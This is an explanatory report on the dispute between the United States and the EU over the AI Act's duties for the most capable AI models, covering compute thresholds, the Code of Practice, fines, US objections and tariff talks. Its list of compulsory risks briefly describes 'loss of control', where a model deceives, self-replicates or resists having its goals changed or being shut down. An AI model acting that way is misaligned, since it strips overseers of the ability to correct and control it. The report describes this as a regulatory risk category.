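# The dispute between the United States and the European Union over EU rules for the most capable AI models

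## What does the EU require of the most capable AI models, and why does it fall mostly on American companies?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that develop the most capable AI models to test them, reduce the dangers they pose, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Most of these companies are American. Members of Congress, parts of the American industry and the US government have opposed the rules, and the government has also linked EU technology law in general to trade.

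The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages, according to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI. The Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, and a longer set of "high-risk" uses, such as software that marks exams, sorts job applications or scores borrowers. The model rules instead apply to the model itself, and its developer must follow them.

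### Which models count

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The GPT models behind ChatGPT are an example. The definition contains no number, so the European Commission supplied one in guidelines, which its *General FAQ* summarises. A model generally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on a large dataset takes roughly that much computation. The threshold is only indicative, and the Commission allows for exceptions above and below it. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right only if the adaptation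 uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

A much smaller group of models carries what the Act calls systemic risk. The text reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page defines this as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

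Nobody can apply that definition to a model still in training, so the Act adds a proxy. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the indicative figure for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* page lists the first criteria for designation as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the computation used. The European Commission also lists evaluations of capability, the number of users, scalability and access to tools.

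Providers can contest the presumption. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the same notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it refuses, they apply from when the model met the threshold, so objecting does not delay them.

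The weakness of the proxy is that the threshold is fixed while training runs keep growing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that the largest training runs grow 4.6 times a year. At that rate, the largest run would be about a hundred times above a threshold set at the frontier three years earlier. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary, and experts and EU governments have urged it to do so. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

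### What the developers must do

The European Commission's *Article 53* text sets out duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give this to regulators on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before the model goes on the market.

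Developers who openly release a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) under a free licence are exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so releasing such a model openly does not remove it from the strictest tier.

For that tier, Article 55 adds four duties, the systemic-risk obligations:

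- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, without undue delay;
- protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, with adequate cybersecurity.

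Providers must notify, document and report, but they do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The duties are also general, and Article 55 does not specify what counts as "adequate" cybersecurity or how much risk may remain after mitigation. To meet these duties, providers can follow an approved code of practice until a European technical standard exists, and the standard once it does. Alternatively, they can persuade the Commission that their own method is adequate.

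### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). A closing message to participants, reproduced by the picture-industry association CEPIC, gives a higher figure of over 1,400, and lists 18 meetings and more than 1,600 written responses across three drafts. Those consulted included AI companies, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, later confirmed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance.

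It has three chapters. The first two, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider and correspond to Article 53. The third, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk and corresponds to Article 55. The third chapter's size reflects how the drafters divided the work. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists four working groups, three on systemic risk (covering risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance) and one on transparency and copyright.

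Signing the code of practice is voluntary, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance. Most of the relevant providers have signed. A company that has not signed must still meet every obligation in Articles 53 and 55, and must show for itself how it complies.

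A signatory to the safety chapter first writes a framework for managing systemic risk. It must confirm this framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then identifies and analyses the model's risks and decides whether they are acceptable, using criteria that it defines and justifies itself. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment from the start. It must complete the full cycle at least once before release and carry out lighter checks throughout the model's life.

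Companies have some freedom in deciding which risks to examine, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that four are compulsory. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page carries the full descriptions:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** The model could enable attacks or accidents with such materials, for instance by making weapons much easier to design or acquire, or much more destructive.
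- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably. The chapter traces this to such causes as misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure, by automating the discovery of software flaws and the code that exploits them.
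- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of decision-makers in high-stakes positions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

These are much narrower than the Act's own definition, which includes risks to fundamental rights and society as a whole. Providers must still look for other systemic risks in those broader areas, and the chapter's examples include discrimination, privacy and the environment. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread through the products built on the model.

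The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. In a statement published with the Code, they named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they had in mind. They also warned that the threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models. They suggested raising it, creating a quick procedure for contesting the presumption, and adding tests based on capability.

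### Enforcement, fines and dates

The AI Office enforces the model rules directly, while the Act splits other enforcement among several bodies. The office is legally part of the European Commission, which imposes the fines. The Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the first tool of choice as "technical compliance dialogues", which are talks between the office's staff and a company's. If talks are not enough, the office can demand information, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, and require the company to reduce a risk. The most drastic power is to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market.

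The European Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* text. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The infringement must be intentional or negligent, and the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. It must also consider the company's commitments under the Code when setting the amount. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, lower or raise the fine.

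American accounts often give a higher figure. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, an article for the Washington think tank ITIF, writes of fines of up to 7% of turnover, but the table of penalties in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows that this tier applies to the banned practices. Nagrath's example is Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year. Three percent of that is about $8.5 billion, and seven percent is nearly $20 billion. Nagrath's underlying complaint still holds, because both percentages apply to a company's entire worldwide revenue. Microsoft's whole AI business was then running at about $13 billion a year, so a maximum fine could take most of what a diversified American company makes from AI.

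The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that came on the market on or after that day. Models released earlier have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, delayed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. It did not change the date when enforcement began for models, as the law firm WSGR noted.

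### Why the rules reach American companies

The model rules apply to companies of any nationality. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* text, the Act binds anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". EU law commonly works this way. A foreign carmaker, for example, has to meet European safety standards for the cars it sells in Europe. The Commission reads "placing on the market" broadly, to include offering a model as a download, through a programming interface or cloud service, or inside an app. Even a model that a company keeps to itself can count if it is used in processes essential to a product the company offers others, or in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU.

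A developer that never offers its model in Europe, in any of these senses, has no obligations under the Act. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That exemption looks narrower for the largest models, since the duty to notify begins when the developer learns that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which may well be before its release. The Commission's reading of these rules is not final, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

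The requirements fall mostly on American companies because most developers of the largest models are American. Nagrath gives 12 developers above the threshold, 7 of them American and 1 European. That count comes from Epoch AI, although the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. Epoch's page lists models and does not sort them by country, but a tally of the names gives the same result.

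| Country | Developers with a model above 10^25 operations | Models on Epoch AI's list |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 26 |
| China | ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu | 4 |
| France | Mistral | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco | 1 |

The figures are less certain than they look because few developers disclose how much computation they used. Epoch often estimates it from a model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It lists another 22 models that it believes fall below the threshold but cannot rule out. Inflection, Aramco and Huawei are included only because of models within about 10% of the threshold. Without them, six of the remaining nine developers are American, so the overall picture hardly changes.

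The bigger problem is that the list is old. Its newest models date from mid-2025, so the figure was already more than a year out of date when it was published in September 2026. Any listed models on sale in Europe therefore have until August 2027 to comply. The count is a fair guide to which companies the rules were going to reach when they began to apply, but a poor one to which models the AI Office can act on today. Twelve is well within the range the Code's drafters had assumed. A more recent chart in Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, with data to August 2026, shows the United States and China together accounting for nearly all the computation that goes into frontier models, so Europe's share has probably not grown much.

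Counting developers may understate the American share of the burden, because the duties depend on sales in Europe and the Chinese companies sell little there. According to figures Nagrath cites, American chatbots draw more than 95% of European chatbot traffic and Chinese ones 0.03%. Among German companies that use AI, more than 76% rely on American models, 2% on DeepSeek and 1% on Qwen, both Chinese. Nagrath concludes that Chinese developers avoid comparable costs and can spend the savings on catching up. But they avoid those costs because they have few European customers. A Chinese company that won a large share of the European market would face the same duties and the same cap on fines.

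### Two other laws: the DMA and the DSA

American complaints about EU technology regulation often do not distinguish the AI Act from two other laws, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA). There is some reason for this, since all three apply to companies outside the EU, as the law firm Cooley observes, and cover the same few American firms. Google, for example, must comply with the AI Act for its Gemini models, the DMA for its search engine and app store, and the DSA for YouTube.

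The laws regulate different things, though. The DMA is a competition law that stops the largest platforms from using their position to shut out rivals. The DSA covers online content, including how platforms deal with illegal posts. Neither law depends on how much computation went into a model or contains the systemic-risk obligations. Article 2 of the AI Act expressly leaves the DSA's liability rules for online intermediaries unchanged. Objections to European "censorship" are therefore usually about the DSA, and those about app stores concern the DMA.

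The DSA and the AI Act are easiest to confuse in the case of Grok, the AI model and chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into the social network X over Grok, after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform. It acted under the DSA, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office's powers over model providers were still seven months away.

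## What has the US government objected to in the EU's AI rules?

American officials under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump have objected to the AI Act, starting more than two years before it entered into force. Many of their complaints were really about the Digital Services Act, digital taxes or European regulation in general. The complaint that dealt most directly with the Code of Practice, an April 2025 letter, is not public.

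### The Biden administration's paper of 2022

In October 2022, while the Act was still a draft, the Biden administration sent comments on it to the Commission and to selected officials in some EU capitals, according to Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules*. The document was a "non-paper", an unofficial statement of position used in diplomacy. Much of it repeated feedback the US had given EU lawmakers that March.

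In its *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), the U.S. government wanted large changes to the EU's AI rules, though its tone was friendly. It praised the EU's "thoughtful architecture" and said that many of its comments grew out of cooperation in the Trade and Technology Council, a forum where the two sides discussed technology policy.

US officials thought the draft's definition of AI was too broad because it included "hand-crafted rules-based systems", which are programs that follow rules a person has written out. They also disliked the draft's labeling of whole categories of use as high-risk. They wanted regulators to assess each system separately, based on the possible threats, the system's weak points, and the likelihood and size of any harm. Companies, they thought, should be able to appeal a high-risk label.

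Their main objection on general-purpose AI was that the draft would have put some of the high-risk duties on any provider whose system might end up in a high-risk use. If a recruitment firm built a language model into software for sorting job applications, for example, the model's developer could have had to manage the risks of that software. The officials argued that a developer often cannot know who will use its system or in what setting, and that applying the risk-management duties to all such developers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". The leading developers of general-purpose AI were large American companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank that republished Euractiv's report.

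Two provisions in the draft also seemed to require developers to share trade secrets with companies that built on their systems. US officials asked the EU to delete the provisions or make clear that they did not require this. The draft let regulators demand source code when "necessary". The officials asked who would decide what was necessary, and wanted the code's owner to have a say.

The officials also worried that the Act could apply widely outside Europe, because the draft did not define "used in the Union". The draft listed strengthening the EU's "digital sovereignty" among the aims of technical standards, and the officials wanted that phrase removed or defined so that standards would not shut out foreign products. They warned that many American agencies would probably stop sharing information with European authorities if the Act might expose the agencies' methods. They also argued,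 on free expression grounds, that a film containing deepfakes should be able to disclose them in the credits, without captions on the picture.

None of these objections concerned the systemic-risk obligations, which did not exist yet. ChatGPT came out the following month, and the EU added the separate tier for the most capable models during negotiations in 2023.

### The Paris speech and the February 2025 memorandum

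The Biden administration later introduced its own reporting duty through an executive order, which required companies to keep the federal government informed about their most powerful AI systems before releasing them. Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office in January 2025 (Fox News, 2025). The White House said at the time that it imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control". So the new administration had rejected this kind of rule at home before it objected to the EU's.

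At an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (transcript in Vance 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that restricting AI's development would unfairly favour the companies already in the lead. He asked for international rules that foster AI instead of strangling it, and said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

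He singled out two European laws, the DSA and the GDPR. He complained that the DSA makes companies remove content and police "so-called misinformation". He said the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, burdens small firms with endless compliance costs, and that some block European users. He added that American AI must stay free of ideological bias and must not become a tool for censorship.

Ten days later, Trump signed a memorandum titled *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025). In it, he accused foreign governments of exerting "extraterritorial authority" over American firms, particularly in technology, and of regulating them more heavily than their own companies. He said such measures violated American sovereignty and exposed sensitive information to "potentially hostile foreign regulators". He made it US policy to respond with measures such as tariffs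 when a foreign fine, tax or rule is discriminatory, disproportionate or designed to transfer money or intellectual property out of American companies.

Trump also ordered an investigation into whether any EU or British policy pushes American companies to design or run their products in ways that undermine free speech. Another order created a way for companies to report foreign rules that hurt them. The text does not name the AI Act, and much of it deals with digital services taxes, as does the White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Issues Directive to Prevent the Unfair Exploitation* (2025). But officials carrying out the policy must also consider any foreign regulation that could "inhibit the growth or intended operation" of an American company, a category broad enough to include the Act.

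### The April 2025 letter against the Code

When the drafting of the Code was nearly over, the US Mission to the EU wrote about it to the Commission and several European governments. Everything known about the letter comes from the press. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025), from the regulatory news service MLex, reported on 25 April that the Mission opposed adopting the Code in its current form. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) reported that a Commission spokesman had confirmed to Bloomberg that the letter had arrived.

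The letter described the Code as excessively burdensome and raised concerns about the whole AI Act, according to an unnamed person cited in The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, a longer version of the Bloomberg report. The Mission asked the EU to address these concerns or suspend the Act's phased implementation. It also offered to send American technical experts to explain the US position, according to PYMNTS, a financial news site.

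*How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) gives the most specific account, because MLex had seen a detailed American commentary. In that commentary, the administration asked the EU to pause the Act or at least fix the Code. It wanted the Code to be more flexible, less prescriptive and closer to the Act, to protect trade secrets better, and to explain how it relates to EU copyright law. The request to stay closer to the Act matches a common complaint at the time that the drafters were using a voluntary document to add duties legislators had never passed.

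These requests concern the Code as a whole, and the reports do not link them to particular safety measures. Much of the Code covers systemic risk, though, so making the Code less prescriptive would very probably have loosened its Safety and Security chapter.

The Commission refused to back down, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. The American companies involved in drafting the code did not seem to join in their government's objections. In Kroet's (2025) *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*, an AI Office official called them "very proactive" and reported seeing no change in their attitude since Trump took office.

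### The AI Action Plan

The White House released its AI strategy, the *2025 AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025, thirteen days after the Code came out. Most of the plan is about removing regulation at home, building data centres and power supply, and selling American AI abroad. The passage on foreign rules comes under a heading about countering Chinese influence and names the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and other international bodies. The White House argued that too many of their efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague "codes of conduct" with cultural agendas at odds with American values. It said others had been influenced by Chinese companies that wanted to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

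The EU is not among the bodies the plan names. The remark about "codes of conduct" may well refer to the voluntary code for AI developers that the G7 adopted in 2023. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, criticized Europe more directly when he presented the plan to reporters. Fox News quoted him as saying that the United States must not follow "Europe's innovation-killing regulatory path".

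In the plan, the White House also takes seriously some of the dangers behind the systemic-risk obligations. It wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and gave cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as examples. Both are among the four risks that the Code requires developers to assess. The plan directs CAISI, the AI testing centre in the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models for these risks "in partnership with" their developers. It also calls for research into how models work and how to control them. But the evaluations depend on developers' cooperation, and the plan imposes no legal duties on them like those in Article 55.

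### The trade-barrier reports

Each spring, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) publishes the National Trade Estimate, a list of foreign trade barriers. An agency that puts a law on such a list is objecting that the law hurts American exports, regardless of what it does for safety. The best-known accounts of how recent editions treat the AI Act come from groups with a stake in the matter.

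NetChoice (2025), a trade association of internet companies, welcomed the 2025 edition, saying it directly addressed "anti-American measures", most notably the DMA and the AI Act. NetChoice had criticised the Biden administration for failing to defend American technology companies in the 2024 edition.

The 2026 edition of the National Trade Estimate Report came out on 31 March. In the announcement by USTR (2026), Trade Representative Jamieson Greer promised to keep addressing the unfair practices it described, but did not mention the AI Act. St. Louis (2026), writing for the consumer group Public Citizen in *Trump's Updated "Special Book"*, criticized the new edition for containing more attacks on digital, climate and health policies. Public Citizen's *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report*, submitted while the 2026 edition was in preparation, list the AI Act among contested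 digital policies. The group argues that the report is a "value judgment" about policy, because for years it has included measures that do not explicitly discriminate against American companies.

### Statements in 2026

At the next international summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios extended the objection from European rules to any global rules. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that AI cannot lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he presented this as a continuation of Vance's effort in Paris to shift the conversation from safety to opportunity.

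However, Brookings, a Washington research institute, points out that in the same speech he called both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity" and said the administration was working with Congress on a national framework. The United States also signed the summit's closing declaration, as did the EU and China. It had not signed the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier.

### Which objections concern the systemic-risk obligations

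| Objection | Where officials raised it | Does it concern the systemic-risk obligations? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and burden | 2022 paper, Vance's speech, April 2025 letter | Yes, through the letter |
| Trade secrets and sensitive information | 2022 paper, February 2025 memorandum, April 2025 letter | Yes |
| Free speech | Vance's speech, February 2025 memorandum | Hardly |
| Sovereignty and unfair treatment | 2022 paper (mildly), February 2025 memorandum | Only as part of foreign regulation in general |
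| Competition with China | Action Plan | Indirectly |
| Opposition to global governance | Kratsios in New Delhi | No, but it would affect a shared limit |

The objection about secrecy has changed least between the two administrations. It fits the systemic-risk obligations well because they require American companies to show a foreign regulator how they found a model's dangerous abilities and how they protect the model from theft.

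The argument about burden has changed more. In 2022, US officials said that a developer cannot control what others do with its system. That objection applies less to Article 55, which mostly covers dangers from the model's own capabilities, because the developer is better placed to test for those. By 2025, the complaint was that the Code was too detailed and went beyond the Act. A government could hold that view and still accept Article 55's four duties.

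Free speech has little to do with testing whether a model could help someone build weapons. Vance's example was the Digital Services Act, and the memorandum was about content moderation. The closest the Safety and Security chapter comes to free speech is harmful manipulation, one of the risks that providers must assess.

The China argument could apply to any rule that slows American developers or raises their costs. Officials have mostly used it when discussing AI policy in general, while Nagrath at ITIF has made the detailed case against the EU's model rules.

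The sovereignty objection applies to the AI Act because the Act covers American companies, and Trump's memorandum backed that objection with a threat of tariffs. Kratsios's rejection of global governance does not strictly cover the Act, which is one jurisdiction's law for its own market. It would apply more directly to a risk level that the US and the EU set together.

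## How have EU technology rules been tied to tariffs and trade talks?

Since the summer of 2025, American officials have offered the EU lower tariffs in return for looser technology rules, and have threatened higher ones over fines and taxes. Nearly all of these offers and threats concern the DMA, the DSA and digital services taxes, which some member states charge on the revenue of large online companies. The AI Act comes up much less often, and officials do not seem to have publicly tied any tariff to its systemic-risk obligations.

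### The joint statement of August 2025

Trump and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen agreed a trade deal in Scotland on 27 July 2025. Under the deal, the US would cap its tariffs on most European goods at 15%, and the EU would drop its tariffs on American industrial goods. The two sides set out the terms on 21 August in the *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (European Commission, 2025).

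Point 17 of the 19 covers digital trade. Both sides "commit to address unjustified digital trade barriers", without defining the phrase, and settle two narrow matters. The EU will not introduce network usage fees, which telecoms companies would charge services such as Netflix for carrying their traffic. Neither side will impose customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software.

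The statement does not mention the DMA, the DSA, the AI Act or digital taxes, although it names other EU laws. These are the deforestation regulation, the carbon levy on imports and two laws on corporate sustainability, and the EU promised to propose changes to one of them. The statement discusses artificial intelligence only as hardware. The EU intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to help keep such technology out of the wrong hands.

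The vague wording of point 17 followed a disagreement. Four days before the joint statement was published, Bloomberg's *EU-US Trade Statement Held Up Over Digital Laws, FT Says* (2025) cited a Financial Times report that the two sides were arguing over how to describe the digital rules. The US wanted to keep concessions on the DSA possible, which the Commission had called unacceptable. Trump did not plan to lower the tariff on European cars until the statement was ready, so the delay was costly for the EU.

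The two sides then interpreted the deal differently. In *Questions and answers on the EU-US Joint Statement*, the European Commission answered "Nothing" to the question of what the deal meant for the DMA and DSA. It wrote that changes to those laws had not been under negotiation and that the statement was a political text with no legal force. Greer said in April 2026 at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the phrase about digital barriers "means something different to me" than to the Commission, according to a transcript in *Jamieson Greer on Not Getting Fooled by Discriminatory EU Tech Regulations* (2026). Because the statement is not binding, no court or trade panel can decide who is right.

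The phrase is loose enough to cover the AI Act, but Greer's example was the DMA, and the Commission's denial dealt only with the DMA and DSA. *July 31, 2025* (2025), a blog's copy of a news article from the week of the deal, is one of the few accounts to mention AI. It describes a months-long American campaign against EU rules on content moderation, digital competition and artificial intelligence. According to the article, the EU refused to treat its regulations as part of the trade talks.

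Shortly before the deal, the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, had urged the EU to refuse to negotiate over its digital rules. In *The EU must keep digital policy off the table* (2025), it conceded that Europe's digital policies needed reform, but argued that the EU should reform them for the sake of its own economy and not to placate Trump. It also said that American demands in the talks were mostly unclear or unrealistic, and that opposition to digital regulation was the only clear priority.

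On 25 August, four days after the statement came out, Trump threatened tariffs and export restrictions against countries that he said were targeting American technology. He named "Digital Taxes, Digital Services Legislation, and Digital Markets Regulations" (Butler, *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech*, 2025). His list closely matches the DSA and DMA but does not mention AI rules. The export restrictions would have covered advanced technology and semiconductors, including the kind of chips the EU had just said it would buy. The Commission replied that the EU and its members had a sovereign right to regulate their own economies (Bloomberg, *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US*, 2025).

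### The steel offer

Tariffs on steel and aluminium were the main issue the trade deal left unresolved. The US had charged 50% on both metals since June 2025. It had promised to cap tariffs on medicines, semiconductors and timber at 15%, but on steel and aluminium the two sides said only that they intended "to consider the possibility" of cooperating against global overcapacity. The US could therefore still offer the EU a valuable concession on metals tariffs.

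Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Greer visited Brussels on 24 November 2025, their first official visit since the deal. There, Lutnick told Bloomberg that the US was talking to the EU about rolling back its technology rules, and that in exchange "we will come up with a cool steel and aluminum deal". Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025) is the clearest evidence of a bargain between tariffs and technology regulation, because it reports a cabinet member proposing one on the record.

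Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice-president in charge of competition policy, rejected the US demand the same day. She said the European digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation", according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025).

Lutnick spoke of digital rules in general, but his more specific remarks were about competition cases. He wanted to "resolve the outstanding cases and move forward", according to Mexico Business News' *US-EU Trade Talks Link Steel Tariffs to EU Tech Rules*, which gives as an example an antitrust penalty of nearly €3 billion against Google. On the day the Americans offered a trade for weaker technology rules, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told them about a recent EU plan to ease AI and data protection rules and cut bureaucracy. Mexico Business News does not report that Lutnick or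 Greer asked for changes to the AI Act, or that either side counted the plan towards a steel deal.

On 15 December, Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's chief negotiator, said in an interview that Europe had adopted its regulations democratically and would "protect our tech sovereignty", according to Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025).

### The December threat against European companies

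Greer had complained a few days earlier that the EU was not moderating its enforcement after the trade deal. The Commission had just fined X and opened antitrust investigations into how Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, used their own AI in their platforms, according to Semafor's *US ‘disappointed’ with EU over Big Tech treatment* (2025). The investigations concerned whether the companies were using their platforms to favour their own AI over that of rivals, not whether a model was dangerous.

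On 16 December, USTR threatened to retaliate. In a social media post, it accused the EU and some member states of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives" against American service providers, and said American law allowed fees or restrictions on foreign services if the US had to respond. It also named European companies that it said had enjoyed free access to the American market for years. According to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*, they included the delivery group DHL, the software company SAP, the consultancy Capgemini, the advertising group Publicis and the AI developer Mistral. An unnamed person familiar with the matter said the government was preparing an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974.

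USTR named Mistral as a possible target for retaliation, for reasons unrelated to the AI Act. Mistral also has to meet the Act's systemic-risk obligations, so restrictions on it would punish a company with the same duties as the American companies they were meant to help.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that EU rules apply equally to all companies operating in the EU, according to LexisNexis. Some Americans also criticized the threat. Luther Lowe, who runs public policy at the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it a betrayal of "little tech", because the DMA helps smaller American firms win business from the tech giants.

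### How Section 301 works

Section 301 lets the US government investigate a foreign practice and respond with trade restrictions. The US Trade Representative (USTR) can open a case on its own initiative after consulting a committee of government agencies. A complaint about regulation best fits Section 301(b), which requires USTR to find that the practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and that it burdens or restricts American commerce. USTR must request consultations with the foreign government, and it invites written comments and holds a hearing before it decides, as it explained when it opened an unrelated case against Germany (USTR, 2026).

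A practice can count as unreasonable without breaking a trade agreement. The US could therefore bring a case against the AI Act without showing that its requirements for model evaluations or incident reports violate any EU promise. It would need to argue that the requirements are unfair or single out American companies, and that they do some harm to American commerce.

It is less clear what would count as singling out American firms. At the Hudson Institute, Greer dismissed the European argument that the DMA applies to everyone equally, saying it applies only to companies above a certain size with business models that "happen to track" those of American firms. A question in the commentary published with the transcript is whether an unequal effect is enough for Greer, or whether the law's design must favour European rivals. The AI Act is vulnerable if the effect is enough, since its computing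 threshold also catches mostly American developers, but the case against it is much harder to make if the design matters. Katherine Tai, Greer's predecessor under Biden, had paid more attention to intent and warned that a measure's effects can look discriminatory even if no discrimination was intended.

The remedies include tariffs on goods as well as fees and restrictions on services. Greer said in April that if American companies could not operate freely in Europe, "then we will control European service providers in the United States". A dispute about software could therefore lead to penalties on European software, European cars, or both.

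Section 301 became more important in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind Trump's April 2025 tariffs did not authorise them. The administration put a temporary 10% tariff on imports worldwide and began looking for a more durable alternative. On 11 March, USTR (2026) opened Section 301 investigations into manufacturing overcapacity in 16 economies, including the EU. The economist Chang Pao-Li, quoted in EUalive's *U.S. proposes new Section 301 tariffs on EU and 13 other partners* (2026), thinks Section 301 has a firmer legal basis because Congress gave USTR the authority directly. Many of the Section 301 tariffs that Trump imposed on China in his first term survived under Biden.

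The change gives Washington a stronger reason to complain about specific foreign laws. Under Section 301, the government must identify a foreign practice, investigate it and show harm before it can impose a tariff. EU technology rules are an obvious candidate for such an investigation, though the administration has so far justified its new tariffs on other grounds.

### From talks to an investigation, April to July 2026

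The two sides were discussing the DMA in spring 2026. Greer told the Hudson Institute that these were the first such talks with the Commission, after years of stonewalling. He also mentioned public pressure to start a Section 301 case immediately.

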